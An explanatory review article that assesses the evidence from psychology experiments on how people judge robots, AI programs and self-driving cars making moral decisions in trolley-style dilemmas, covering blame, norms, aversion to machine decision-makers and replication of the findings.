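# How reliable are experiments on public attitudes to machine moral decisions?

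## What do these experiments ask people, and how are the answers measured?

Since about 2015, psychologists have run experiments on how the public judges machines that make moral decisions. Participants usually read a short story in which a robot, a self-driving car or a medical program faces a choice with lives at stake, and then answer questions about it. Many studies also ask about a human in the same position, so that researchers can compare the two sets of answers. The work belongs to moral psychology, the study of how people form moral judgements and act on them. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, count over six thousand articles in that field since 2010.

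The stories are based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path, and people tend to find this much harder to accept. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can be harmed or killed to save a larger number of people. Researchers call the option that saves the most lives the utilitarian choice, and they call whoever makes the decision the agent.

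For years the agent in these experiments was always human. In 2015 Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and several colleagues put a robot at the switch. A year later Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan turned to self-driving cars, and they then helped to run the Moral Machine, an online experiment that drew millions of participants. Other groups studied decisions about parole, surgery and drone strikes. One project ran more than 80 randomised experiments, from which *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) concludes that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

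By 2024, when Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff reviewed the field in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, it also covered cancer detection, criminal justice and the matching of kidney donors to patients. Two of the ten papers in the 2025 special issue of *Cognition* on morality and AI together report over 20 studies on when people judge a human and a machine differently for the same decision. One paper uses the trolley dilemma and the other uses euthanasia. A narrower review, *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026), found 36 studies on whether people see machines as moral agents.

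Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, argues that a list of ethical principles is often not enough to guide a machine, because the principles conflict and the machine also needs a weight for each one. Suppose a diagnostic program can either give its best answer now without being able to explain it, or order further tests that would make the answer explainable but take time. The usual lists include both beneficence and transparency but do not rank them. Similarly, a program that pairs kidney donors with patients has to weigh a patient's age against years of waiting and distance from the hospital. Developers must set these weights whether or not they know what other people would accept, and asking the public can provide evidence about that.

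As Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, broad principles such as dignity and privacy are hard to quantify, so psychologists have mostly studied dilemmas in which a scarce resource, such as a kidney or a safe position on the road, goes to one person and not another. There is far more evidence on whom people think a car should save than on how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation.

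### One experiment from start to finish

Malle's group set its 2015 story in a coal mine. Four miners are on a runaway train and will die if it stays on course. Either a human repairman or a repair robot, depending on the version, stands at a switch that can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. A vignette is a short written or pictured story like this one, which participants read and then judge. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used the same dilemma in three further studies.

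A computer randomly assigns each participant to read one of two versions, which are identical except for the agent. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in age, religion and feelings about technology. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the agent is the likely cause. Random assignment works well for this comparison even when all the participants are students, but it does not make them representative of the public.

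Researchers often split the two groups into four by telling half of each that the agent switched the train and the other half that it did nothing. Everyone then answers a question, such as whether or how much the agent deserves blame, by choosing yes or no or marking a point on a scale. The researchers compare the groups' average answers.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used this design, with the classic trolley in place of the mine train. The 195 undergraduates read about either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program", learned whether the agent had diverted the trolley, and rated the agent's blame on a 100-point slider. Average blame was 44.0 for the AI and 31.6 for the human. If the type of agent made no difference, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments (p = 0.001). Psychologists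 conventionally call a result statistically significant when this probability is below one in twenty.

These students blamed the AI more whatever it did. Any difference in how people judge a human and a machine that make the same decision in the same situation is a human-robot asymmetry, and this is a simple one. A stronger claim is that people hold the two to different rules, for instance that a robot should sacrifice the one miner and a human should not. To support that claim, researchers need to show that the gap between judgments of acting and of holding back is larger for one agent than for the other, or runs the opposite way. Malle and Scheutz report such a pattern for the mine train, but Zhang and colleagues looked for one and found none. This difference between differences is also harder to measure. With a fixed number of participants spread over four groups, its margin of error is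 twice that of a simple comparison of human and machine, so equal precision takes four times as many people.

### What to do, who decides, whom to blame

A participant can think, without contradiction, that a robot at the switch should save the four miners, that nobody should have put a robot there, and that the mining company is to blame for the death on the side rail. Yet people in public debate, and sometimes researchers, treat evidence about one of these judgments as evidence about another.

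Studies of what a machine should do assume that the machine makes the decision. The Moral Machine, for example, asks which road users a car should spare, not whether a car should be choosing. Bigman and Gray separated these two questions in their 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They observed that much research had examined the rules machines should follow, but little had examined whether people wanted machines to make moral decisions at all. They defined aversion as seeing a moral decision as less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does. Their driving vignette, which describes no accident, tells participants that a human driver, or a computer program, will make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and asks whether that is appropriate.

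People assign blame after an event, and they can do so even when it involved no dilemma. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no trade-off between harms, but people may still hold the car, its maker or the person in the driving seat responsible.

Zhang and colleagues found more blame for the AI in the trolley story and concluded that people are averse to AI making moral decisions. That may be so, but their sliders asked about the agent's behaviour, not whether an AI should have been making the decision. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force and rejected the same decision from a machine, but accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. It argues that a general aversion should show up equally in every decision a machine makes. That goes slightly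 too far, since people could have a mild general dislike of machine decisions alongside strong objections to particular acts. Still, an objection to forced medication by a machine does not show that people object to machine decisions in general.

### "Permissible", "should", "wrong" and "blame"

Even with the story and the agent fixed, the researcher has to pick a word for the question.

| Word | A question about the mine train | What the answer concerns |
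|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Is it permissible for the robot to switch the train? | Whether the rules allow an act, usually before it happens |
| Should | Should the robot switch the train? | Which act the rules call for, usually before it happens |
| Wrong | Was it morally wrong for the robot to switch the train? | An intentional act, and the reasons for it |
| Blame | How much blame does the robot deserve? | The agent, including what it intended and could have prevented |

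In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) argues that these words tap different mental processes, with blame drawing on the most information. In the 2015 data, for example, 65% of participants said yes when asked before the decision whether switching was permissible. Of those who learned that the agent had switched, 49% called it wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" were simply the opposite of "permissible". Participants who judged permissibility explained their answers mainly in terms of consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more to rules and to the agent's state of mind.

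Other researchers think the problem is minor. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people 15 vignettes and asked each person to judge them using one of four adjectives, preceded by "morally" for half the participants. Average disapproval on a nine-point scale was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The researchers judged these differences small enough for studies with different wordings to be compared. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people use all the terms and found that "should" drew harsher verdicts on the utilitarian option than "wrong", "blame" or "impermissible" did. Telling people the act was illegal had the most effect on their answers about impermissibility. (Malle's review lists this study among those that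 found no difference, but the paper reports one for "should".) Malle objects that the studies finding no difference all asked about acts already done and used graded scales, which may push people to treat "permissible" as another word for "not wrong".

A shift of a third of a point in everyone's answers would hardly matter for research on machines. The greater concern is that the gap between human and machine may depend on the word used in the question. The students who blamed the AI more than the railway worker saw no significant difference between the two in permissibility or wrongness. Significance on one scale but not another does not by itself prove that the scales differ, but the gap in blame was roughly five times the gap in permissibility. Malle cites further experiments in which blame varied with the different justifications that people granted to human and machine agents, while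 judgements of what the agent should do did not. A headline that people "judge robots differently" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question they were asked.

### Effect size, power and replication

Effect size is the size of a difference, as distinct from the confidence that there is one. For yes-or-no answers the plainest measure is percentage points. In the 2015 data 49% called switching wrong and 15% called not switching wrong, a gap of 34 points. Ratings need a common yardstick, because one point means more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point slider. Cohen's *d* supplies it by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread:

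*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / SD

In Bigman and Gray's driving study, the average acceptability rating was 4.33 out of 5 for the human driver and 2.80 for the computer program. The standard deviation within the two groups was about 0.96, so *d* is 1.53 / 0.96, or about 1.60. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the computer version about 87% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is twice the threshold for a large effect. For the gap in blame that Zhang and colleagues found, *d* is about 0.47.

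Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Bigman and Gray assumed a *d* of 0.5 and calculated that they needed 105 people per version for a power of 95%. With 20 per version, power falls to about 33%. With groups that small, an observed difference must also reach a *d* of roughly 0.64 to count as significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, any significant result exaggerates it.

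A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials and method on new participants, for example by giving them the original mine train text. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with different materials or measures, as Zhang and colleagues did with their railway worker and sliders. When a conceptual replication fails, the hypothesis may be false, or the new materials may have changed something important, and researchers often cannot tell which.

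Two practices limit researchers' freedom to adjust their analysis after seeing the results. In preregistration, researchers publicly file their plan before collecting data. Bigman and Gray did this for the driving study, and their plan included a rule to drop anyone who failed a comprehension question. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the study in advance. For example, a journal might agree to publish a 2,000-person repeat of the mine train experiment whether or not participants judged the robot and the repairman differently.

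None of this guarantees external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, situations and times. Someone who approves of the robot's choice on a screen may feel differently when an employer installs such a robot at the mine.

Moral psychologists learned the importance of these safeguards from their own field. In 2008 Simone Schnall and two colleagues reported that people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film clip judged moral vignettes less severely. The experiment had 43 participants and an effect size (*d*) of −0.85. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports a preregistered direct replication with Schnall's materials and 126 participants, which found an effect of 0.01. For the trolley problem, one of the vignettes, the difference was −0.78 in the original experiment and 0.08 in the replication.

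Other findings fared better. In Schweinsberg et al. (2015), 25 research groups repeated studies of ten moral judgement effects that one researcher and his collaborators had not yet published. Six effects held up on every criterion, one was smaller, one held only in the culture where it was first found, and the replications did not support the other two. A much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications had very high statistical power, and 151 of the claims (55%) produced a significant result in the original direction. The typical correlation shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the project retested only positive results, including some that were inflated by chance. Neither project focused on research about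 machines, so their results are a reason for caution about that research but can't be used to estimate how much of it would replicate.

Replication rates also depend on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compared 13 scoring methods, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. For example, a 60-person repeat of the handwashing paper's companion experiment, which used cleanliness-related words instead of soap, found a *d* of −0.47, with a margin of error that just included zero. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, an online record of replications, lists that repeat as successful, but the team that ran the larger replication classed it as uninformative.

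## Do people apply different moral rules to robots and to humans?

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to put a robot at the switch of the mine train. Their paper, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reports two online experiments with 316 people in all. They concluded that people apply different norms, or rules about what an agent may or should do, to robots and humans, and expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one miner to save four. Repeat experiments over the past ten years have weakened that claim, but a narrower claim about blame has held up better.

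### The 2015 experiments

In the first experiment, participants said whether switching the train was permissible before they learned what the agent did. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) later reanalysed the answers of 127 people, about 64 for each agent. They found that 73.5% had called the switch permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human. In groups that small, chance would often produce a gap of eight points (p = 0.36).

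The second experiment gave much stronger results. Participants learned what the agent had done and said whether it was morally wrong. Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that 49% called it wrong when the human switched the train and 15% when he held back. The pattern reversed for the robot, with 13% objecting to switching and 30% to holding back. The four versions had at most about 47 readers each on average, but the difference between the two patterns was still statistically significant (p < 0.001). Average blame for the human was 60 out of 100 for switching and 12 for holding back, compared with 40 and 29 for the robot.

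The evidence for "different norms" therefore came mainly from people's judgments of completed acts. Answers to the most direct question about norms, whether the agent may switch the train, showed no clear difference between robots and humans.

### Repeats from the same laboratory

In an early follow-up, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a reworded mine story in which the collision with the lone miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. The difference between judgments of the human and the robot disappeared. Overall, 36% called switching wrong and 16% called holding back wrong, whichever agent they read about, and the blame ratings followed the same pattern. Perhaps people hold humans and robots to one standard when the killing is instrumental. But the researchers also noted that the 2015 text was ambiguous. Some readers may have thought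 that the repairman was using the miner as a means while the robot was only accepting his death as a side effect, so they would have been judging different acts.

The three studies that Malle and Scheutz published in 2016 were much larger, with 633, 941 and 423 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The original text mentioned only "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", and the researchers wanted to know what sort of robot people pictured. They commissioned drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI system and a human repairman. Participants saw one of the four drawings with the story, except for some in the third study who read the text alone. The text was the same for the mechanical and humanoid robots.

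None of the three studies reproduced the 2015 reversal in wrongness judgments. In the third, 18% of participants said it was wrong for the mechanical robot to intervene and 24% said it was wrong for it not to, compared with 25% and 20% for the human. The contrast between the agents was in the same direction as in 2015, but it was 11 percentage points instead of 51 and was not significant (p = 0.31). Malle and Scheutz said that by then their laboratory usually found only a weak effect on wrongness or none.

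Blame ratings gave stronger evidence of a difference, but not consistently. In the first study, people blamed the human more for switching than for holding back, and the mechanical robot slightly more for holding back (p = 0.014), but only when the text used neutral language about switching the train. The second study, the largest, did not reproduce this result. Participants blamed every agent more for acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, which were too close to tell apart.

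In the third study, the researchers replaced the switch with a chute. The agent opens it, dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train, and a miner dies. The asymmetry returned, but the evidence for it was borderline. For participants who read the text without a picture, the paper reports p = 0.031. This matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.06. With a picture of the mechanical robot, it was 0.08.

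Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people judge a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human but judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human. The evidence for this is thin. It is mostly that judgments of the mechanical robot differed significantly from judgments of the human, while judgments of the humanoid robot did not. That pattern can arise even when people judge the two robots almost alike. In the first study, a direct comparison between the robots found no significant difference (p = 0.11).

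### The claim about norms gives way

Komatsu and colleagues repeated the mine experiment in Japan, asking about permissibility first and blame afterwards. Of 503 Japanese adults, 64.7% said it was permissible for the robot to switch the train and 54.8% said the same of the human (p = 0.03). They then ran the chute story in Japan and the United States at the same time and analysed the answers of 712 Japanese students and 422 American adults. The students were again more permissive towards the robot, with 50.6% saying it could open the chute and 39.7% saying the human could. Among the Americans, the figures were 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human.

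The only clear difference in norms appeared in Japan, whereas the 2015 claim was about Americans. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a difference in Japan only. They reasoned that people there tend to keep the same social ties for life, which may make it harder to accept that a person sacrifices someone, and that this reluctance need not extend to robots. They also mentioned unpublished American repeats of the 2015 study in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. Malle and Scheutz had co-written the 2015 paper, whose subtitle said that people apply different norms to humans and robots. But in a 2021 book chapter, also called *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, they wrote that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents (Malle and Scheutz, 2021).

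*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, published in *Cognition* in 2025 by Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues, reports thirteen studies. According to Chen and Xie's summary in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), the studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for choosing not to act.

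The Japanese and American data show the same pattern of blame. In the chute experiment, participants from the two countries combined gave the human 41.2 points of blame for acting and the robot 42.4. For holding back, the human received 14.3 and the robot 23.7, a gap with a *d* of 0.36. The human-robot gap was larger for holding back than for acting, but the *d* for this difference was only 0.15 (p = 0.02). Komatsu and colleagues cite an average of 0.25 for the same difference across an earlier series with more than 3,000 American participants. Both 0.15 and 0.25 are small by the usual conventions. Among the Americans in the chute experiment, the gap for holding back was not significant on its own.

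People may excuse the human because they can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill someone, even to save four others. They cannot easily imagine a robot in that state, so they see less to excuse. If this is right, people could apply the same rule to both and still blame the human less, because the human has a better excuse for breaking it.

Komatsu and colleagues have some evidence for this. Looking only at participants who had said that the agent could permissibly open the chute and then learned that it had not, they found that people blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, with nearly the same gap in both countries. One limitation is that an agent breaks no rule by declining to do something merely permissible. This matters little for the train switch, at least, because 626 of the 669 people in Chen and Xie's experiment who called switching permissible also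 said that the agent should do it. A more serious limitation is that nobody in this analysis reported imagining themselves in the repairman's place, so the analysis separates blame from norms but does not show that empathy explains the gap.

### A different pattern in China

Yuyan Zhang and three colleagues at Wuhan and Tsinghua universities, who were not part of this group, ran three experiments with about 625 undergraduates. In the first, the trolley experiment, students blamed the AI more than the human whether or not it acted, and rated its behaviour as less moral (53.1 versus 61.7 on a 100-point scale). If people merely excused humans for not acting, we would not expect them to blame the AI more for acting too.

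The second experiment, with 194 students and the footbridge dilemma, found no difference between the AI and the human. In the third, 236 students read both stories. Its results match the first two only loosely, though Zhang and colleagues present them as consistent. The gap in average blame in the trolley story fell from 12 points to less than 4. There was also a gap in permissibility, 50.0 for the AI against 58.6 for the human (p = 0.01), which the first experiment had not found. This gap conflicts with the 2015 claim, since these students were less willing to let the machine decide either way. Each experiment also used four rating scales, so a difference on at least one of them is fairly likely to arise by chance.

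The students' blame ratings seem less unusual when compared with the earlier ones. The figures below are average ratings on sliders from no blame to the most possible blame.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Machine acts | Machine holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first study, neutral text | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
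| Malle and Scheutz, third study, no picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third study, picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries, chute | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, third experiment, trolley | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

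In every row, people blamed the machine more than the human for holding back. After 2015 the gap ranges from about 4 to 10 points. Blame for acting was less consistent. People blamed the human far more than the robot in the early American studies, about equally in Japan, and considerably less in the first Chinese experiment. The third Chinese experiment resembles the early American studies, since people blamed the machine 10 points more than the human for holding back and 3 points less for acting. Zhang and colleagues do not read it this way, and their tests of whether the agent changed the effect of acting were not significant, so this is only a resemblance. The table omits the second study from 2016 because the paper gives only the differences between acting and holding back. It also omits the footbridge story, in which the Chinese students blamed the AI about 2 points less than the human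 for holding back.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers treat people who reject the idea of blaming a machine. In the 2016 studies, between 23% and 36% of those asked to blame a machine said it was not a proper target of blame, for instance because it only follows its programmers. Many of them set the slider to zero, and the 2016 averages in the table include their answers. Komatsu and colleagues excluded such people. In the chute experiment, they dropped 151 of the 703 people who had read about the robot.

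Excluding people who reject the question is reasonable, because a zero from them does not mean they think the robot did well. But it removes people only from the robot group, while participants with the same opinions about machines stay in the human group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. If everyone whom Komatsu and colleagues removed had answered zero and stayed in, the robot's average blame for holding back would drop from 23.7 to about 19. The gap would shrink from 9 points to about 4, which is close to what the 2016 studies found with everybody included. The direction of the effect is the same with or without these participants, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two.

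### When the story mentions the programmers

Chen and Xie, at the University of Hong Kong, ran the largest test of norms by researchers outside Malle's group. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas to match the population on sex, age and ethnicity. They preregistered the main analysis and used the original mine train scenario, with a drawing. Each participant read one of four versions and answered yes or no on whether switching the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

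Two versions repeated the earlier comparison between a repairman and a robot. A third described the same robot but added that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to switch the train, and whether they should.

| Who or what participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
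| Robot, no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the ordinary robot scored the same on permissibility. The robot scored 5.6 points higher on "should", which is the direction claimed in 2015, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.143). A sample of this size could still miss a real gap of several points. Across the American studies, the robot's lead on permissibility was 8 points among 127 people in 2015, then minus 2 among 422, and then zero among roughly 500.

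Approval fell when the text mentioned programmers, which Chen and Xie call a programmer visibility effect. Overall, the four versions differed significantly on both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and 0.006 for "should"), but the individual comparisons were less consistent. Fewer people called switching permissible for the programmed robot than for the ordinary robot (p = 0.029) or the repairman (p = 0.027). On "should", approval was lower than for the ordinary robot by 10.4 points for the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points for the engineers (p = 0.001).

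The other four comparisons miss the conventional threshold. On permissibility, the engineers were about 8 points below the ordinary robot (p = 0.053) and the repairman (p = 0.050). On "should", the programmed robot was 4.8 points below the repairman (p = 0.233) and the engineers were 7.8 points below him (p = 0.058). Under a strict correction for eight comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006, only the 13.4-point gap would remain significant. The overall tests make it likely that something changed, but the claim in the paper's abstract that participants reasoned in a "markedly more deontological" way (more by rules and less by outcomes) is too strong for these numbers.

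Chen and Xie argue that the people who design a machine are a separate target of moral judgment, with their own norms. But in their data, approval was about as low for the programmed robot as for the engineers, so it apparently depended on whether programming was mentioned, not on whether participants were judging a person or a machine.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may dislike more than a single act. Or the mention of programming may remind people that someone has handed a life-and-death decision to a machine. The written explanations partly support the second reason. A language model sorted them by theme, and the share objecting to robots as moral decision makers rose from 7.6% for the ordinary robot to 12.4% for the programmed one. But the share was only 5.6% for the engineers, so this objection can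 hardly explain the low approval in that case.

The 2015 text did not mention who had built or programmed the robot. If adding one sentence can lower approval by nine or ten points, then an experiment with the original text measures attitudes to a robot that seems to have no makers. Some participants evidently think of the makers anyway, as the people who refused to blame the robot in 2016 did.

### Where each claim stands

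| Claim | First result | Later results | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sacrifice is more permissible for a robot than for a human | 73.5% against 65.4% in 2015, not significant | No difference among Americans in 2021 or 2026; a lead of 10 to 11 points for the robot in Japan; the reverse in one of two Chinese trolley experiments | Not supported in the United States; unsettled elsewhere |
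| People think it wrong for a human to act and for a robot to hold back | A contrast of 51 points in 2015 | Not significant in any of the three 2016 studies or in the Chinese trolley experiments | Did not replicate |
| People blame a robot more than a human for holding back | 29 against 12 in 2015 | Same direction in the later switch and chute results with full figures, usually by 4 to 10 points; about 2 points the other way in the Chinese footbridge results | Probably real for switch and chute stories, but small |
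| The asymmetry in blame applies to mechanical-looking robots only | First study of 2016 | Absent in the second study, borderline in the third | Tentative |
| Approval falls when the story mentions programmers | 2026, by 5 to 13 points | No repeat so far | Plausible, from one experiment |

The claim that people blame machines more than humans applies only to cases where the agent could have sacrificed one person to save several and did not. These studies don't consistently show how the public will react when a machine does kill the one person, because the ratings for acting vary so much between them.

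### How independent are the repeats?

Malle and Scheutz co-wrote the 2015 paper, the 2016 studies, the Japanese-American comparison and the thirteen studies of 2025. Three of their five co-authors on the 2025 paper had also worked on the 2015 or 2021 papers. The 2025 series may include the unpublished repeats that Komatsu and colleagues cited in 2021, so adding up all the reported studies could count some participants twice. The same researchers also chose the wording, the blame slider and the rules for excluding people. If one of those choices helps produce the effect, an experiment that repeats the choice will reproduce both the effect and the mistake.

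The group published its failed 2016 study in detail, although the paper would have looked better without it, and gave up its claim about norms. This candour about unfavourable results makes its remaining claim about blame more credible.

That claim still lacks a good independent test. Chen and Xie used the mine story but did not ask about blame. Zhang and colleagues asked students about blame using a different text, and their two trolley experiments gave conflicting results on whether people blame the machine whatever it does or mainly for failing to act. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied interactions between humans and autonomous machines and found that people blamed whichever agent broke a norm, and that this effect was no different for machines. Their studies did not repeat the mine story, so they do not refute the narrow claim, but they suggest that it may not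 extend far beyond similar stories.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one scenario, the runaway train or trolley. Bonnefon's editorial describes a 2025 paper by Liu and four colleagues, *Morality on the road*, that compares what people find acceptable from human and machine drivers in a traffic dilemma. Other scenarios can give different answers. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people preferred a robot that rescued one innocent victim to one that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

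The mine train dilemma may also be poorly suited to detecting different norms. Chen and Xie cite Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff, who think a difference is unlikely to appear where most people already favour the option that saves the most lives. When more than 70% want the human to switch the train, the robot's figure has limited room to be higher. Komatsu and colleagues made a similar suggestion after finding their clearest difference in norms with the chute, a harder case that divided opinion almost evenly. But the Americans in that experiment were just as divided, at about 55%, and they did not distinguish between the robot and the human.

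## Do people object to machines making moral decisions, and do they blame them more?

In the mine train story, participants judge only what a robot already at the switch does. Bigman and Gray asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. In their studies of driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes, people found it less acceptable for a machine to decide than for a human. Later experiments mostly agree, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the decision and on what participants know about the machine. Studies contradict each other on whether people blame machines more than humans.

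### The nine studies

Bigman and Gray recruited Americans and Canadians through Mechanical Turk. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine decision-maker. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to make the decision, whether it should do so, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. The table shows average acceptability, where 5 is the most acceptable.

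| Decision | People recruited | Human | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| The same strike, without a line about compassion | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike with a good or a bad outcome | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
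| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Risky surgery, with success rates | 482 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.38 |

(For the first drone study the paper prints a *d* of 1.26, but its averages and standard deviations give 1.17.)

To test whether people object to machines only because they expect them to choose badly, Bigman and Gray told participants in the surgery and drone studies what the decision-maker chose and how it turned out. A good outcome raised the ratings of the officer and the computer by similar amounts, and the gap between them remained.

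One good outcome is weak evidence that a machine is reliable, though. The smallest gap in the table, about half the size of the gap in the first surgery study, comes from the only one of these studies in which participants learned the decision-maker's success rate. This comparison is only suggestive because the stories differed in other ways too, but some of the aversion in the driving and parole studies may have been doubt about competence. Such doubt probably doesn't explain all of it, because a computer with a 95% success rate still scored no higher than a doctor with a 75% success rate (2.63 against 2.94, p = 0.07).

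None of the studies included a decision without moral stakes for comparison, so the results don't show that the aversion is specific to morality. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people may dislike other machine decisions as well.

### Does a missing mind explain the aversion?

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel, and they see machines as lacking in both. In the parole study, participants gave a supercomputer called CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and foresight, and 1.20 for the capacity to feel emotions such as fear and compassion. They gave a human parole committee 3.88 and 3.70.

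To connect these ratings to acceptability, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference runs through some intermediate variable. With two such variables, the calculation is:

gap in acceptability = (difference in thinking × its weight) + (difference in feeling × its weight) + remainder

In the parole study, each extra point for thinking went with about 0.68 points more acceptability among people who read about the same decision-maker and gave it the same score for feeling. The committee scored 1.15 points higher on thinking, so thinking accounts for 0.78 of the total acceptability gap of about 1.6 points. The difference in feeling was much larger, at 2.5 points, but each point for feeling went with only 0.07 points more acceptability, so feeling accounts for 0.18. The remaining 0.64 is unexplained.

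This calculation cannot by itself establish the explanation. Participants were randomly assigned to read about a human or a machine, so the differences in the ratings are real effects of the story. But their beliefs about whether CompNet can think were not randomly assigned. The weights are correlations, and they could arise because people who dislike computers rate them lower on every question. People may also judge acceptability first and then rate the decision-maker's mind to match. The paper lists the mind questions after the acceptability questions in the surgery and drone studies. In the drone study with two outcomes, participants rated the decision-maker as having more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 against 2.56), so these ratings partly reflect the outcome.

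The results also varied from study to study. In the parole study, thinking accounted for about half of the gap and feeling for a tenth. In the first drone study, thinking accounted for a sixth and feeling for two thirds. The small role of feeling in the parole study is odd, since participants had just read that victims' emotional testimony was important to the decision.

A better test is to vary the decision-maker's capacity to think or feel and measure whether acceptability changes. When Bigman and Gray did this with a human officer, people found him more acceptable if he had a high capacity for thinking (by 0.56 points) or for feeling (by 0.48). To test a machine, they played 240 people a recording of a medical computer that either spoke flatly and denied having emotions or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. The expressive version raised ratings of the computer's capacity to feel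 from 1.14 to 1.95, but had no clear effect on acceptability, which went from 2.29 to 2.43 (p = 0.32). Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine is also unnerving, which could cancel out the benefit. A simpler possibility is that the recording convinced few people, since 1.95 is still a low score.

*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) got a clearer result from 793 students at two Swiss universities, who judged an AI that decides whether to convict someone of a minor assault. They rated the AI 0.45 points more acceptable on a five-point scale when it could empathise with the accused and the victim, and 0.26 points more acceptable when it always reached the same verdict on the same facts. Most of the students rated all four combinations, so they could easily see what had changed. They also read that the AI's empathy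 influenced its decision, so they may have valued its attention to individual circumstances more than the feeling itself. Schenk did not include a human judge, so the experiment can't show how far empathy would close the gap between humans and machines.

### What makes a machine more acceptable

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Only 4 chose the computer, while 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Most people were therefore willing to involve a machine if a human made the final decision.

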